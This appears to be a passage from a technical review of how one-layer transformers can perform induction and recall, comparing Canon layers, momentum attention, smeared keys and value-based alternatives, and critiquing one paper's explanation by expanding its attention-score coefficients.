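Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) introduced "Canon layers", which mix neighbouring tokens at up to four places in each transformer block. On a recall task with sequences of length 500, a one-layer model with Canon layers and an ordinary two-layer model both reached 100% accuracy with a residual stream of 16 dimensions. An ordinary one-layer model needed at least 128 dimensions.

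*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) reports that Canon layers at all four places add only 0.07–0.15% to a transformer's parameters. It also cites the Part 4.1 result that even fixed random mixing weights gave large gains, which suggests that access to neighbouring tokens matters more than the exact weights. But Canon layers can also mix information outside the attention layer, so they isolate the role of the keys less well than smeared keys do.

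### Momentum attention

Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, adds the difference between neighbouring positions to both queries and keys:

q̂_i = q_i + γ(q_i − q_{i−1})

k̂_j = k_j + γ(k_j − k_{j−1})

The values do not change. On associative recall, Maitra reports 83.4% accuracy for a one-layer model with γ = 4 and 1.2% for the same model with γ = 0. A separate induction test gave 98.7% with momentum and 12.4% without it.

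Maitra explains these results with an analogy to physics, saying that the change gives the model access to "velocity" and acts as a high-pass filter, which responds more strongly to signals that vary than to constant ones. The measured accuracy does not depend on this analogy, and multiplying out the attention score explains the results more directly.

| Comparison | Coefficient | Value at γ = 4 |
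|---|---|---|
| Current token with source token | (1 + γ)² | 25 |
| Current token with the token before the source | −γ(1 + γ) | −20 |
| Token before the current one with source token | −γ(1 + γ) | −20 |
| Token before the current one with the token before the source | γ² | 16 |

Induction requires comparing the current token with the token before the source. This comparison has a negative coefficient, so a head that scores identical tokens positively would avoid B. The head can attend to B if it learns to score identical tokens negatively, which reverses the sign of every row. It must then also avoid attending to copies of the token just before the current one, perhaps by using position.

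Maitra instead credits the last comparison, which is highest where both the current token and its predecessor match an earlier pair. That position holds the earlier A, and since the values are unchanged, a head that attended there would copy A again instead of B. The explanation therefore does not account for induction, even if the accuracy figures are right. Those figures need independent replication, because the paper is a single-author preprint and several entries in its reference list have placeholder identifiers.

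### Other abilities and other routes

Adding the preceding token to the keys allows induction, but it could also make ordinary copying more selective. For example, a head could attend to "Obama" after "President" but ignore it after "Michelle". This selectivity might contribute to the better in-context learning score of the smeared one-layer model. One could test this by mixing each key with the key two positions back instead. The layer would have the same number of parameters and just as much extra context, but a head that found a match would attend to the second token after the earlier A. If the score still improved abruptly, induction could not be the whole explanation.

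An altered layer that can represent induction may also not learn it. The layer that Kawata and colleagues studied received the previous token as part of its input, but it still learned the positional shortcut when the training sequences varied too little. In a simpler example from Xu and colleagues, a model trained only on "A B A" can predict B by copying the token just before the current one, but the same rule predicts C after "A B C A", where induction would predict B.

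Li and colleagues proved that a layer can also put the missing information in the values instead of the keys, by adding the next token to each value. In "A B C A", the last A attends equally to both As. The first has B as its value, and the second has nothing because no token follows it, so doubling the output gives B. This works when the model answers only at the end of the text. An ordinary language model predicts at every position during training, and each position can attend to itself, so the value there would contain the token the model has to predict.

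A sufficiently wide one-layer transformer with an MLP can even do without the extra information. According to Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, its attention can gather most of the context into one position, where the MLP then finds the answer. This is how the ordinary one-layer model solved the recall task, although it needed eight times the width. An attention-only model cannot do this because it has no MLP to find the answer.
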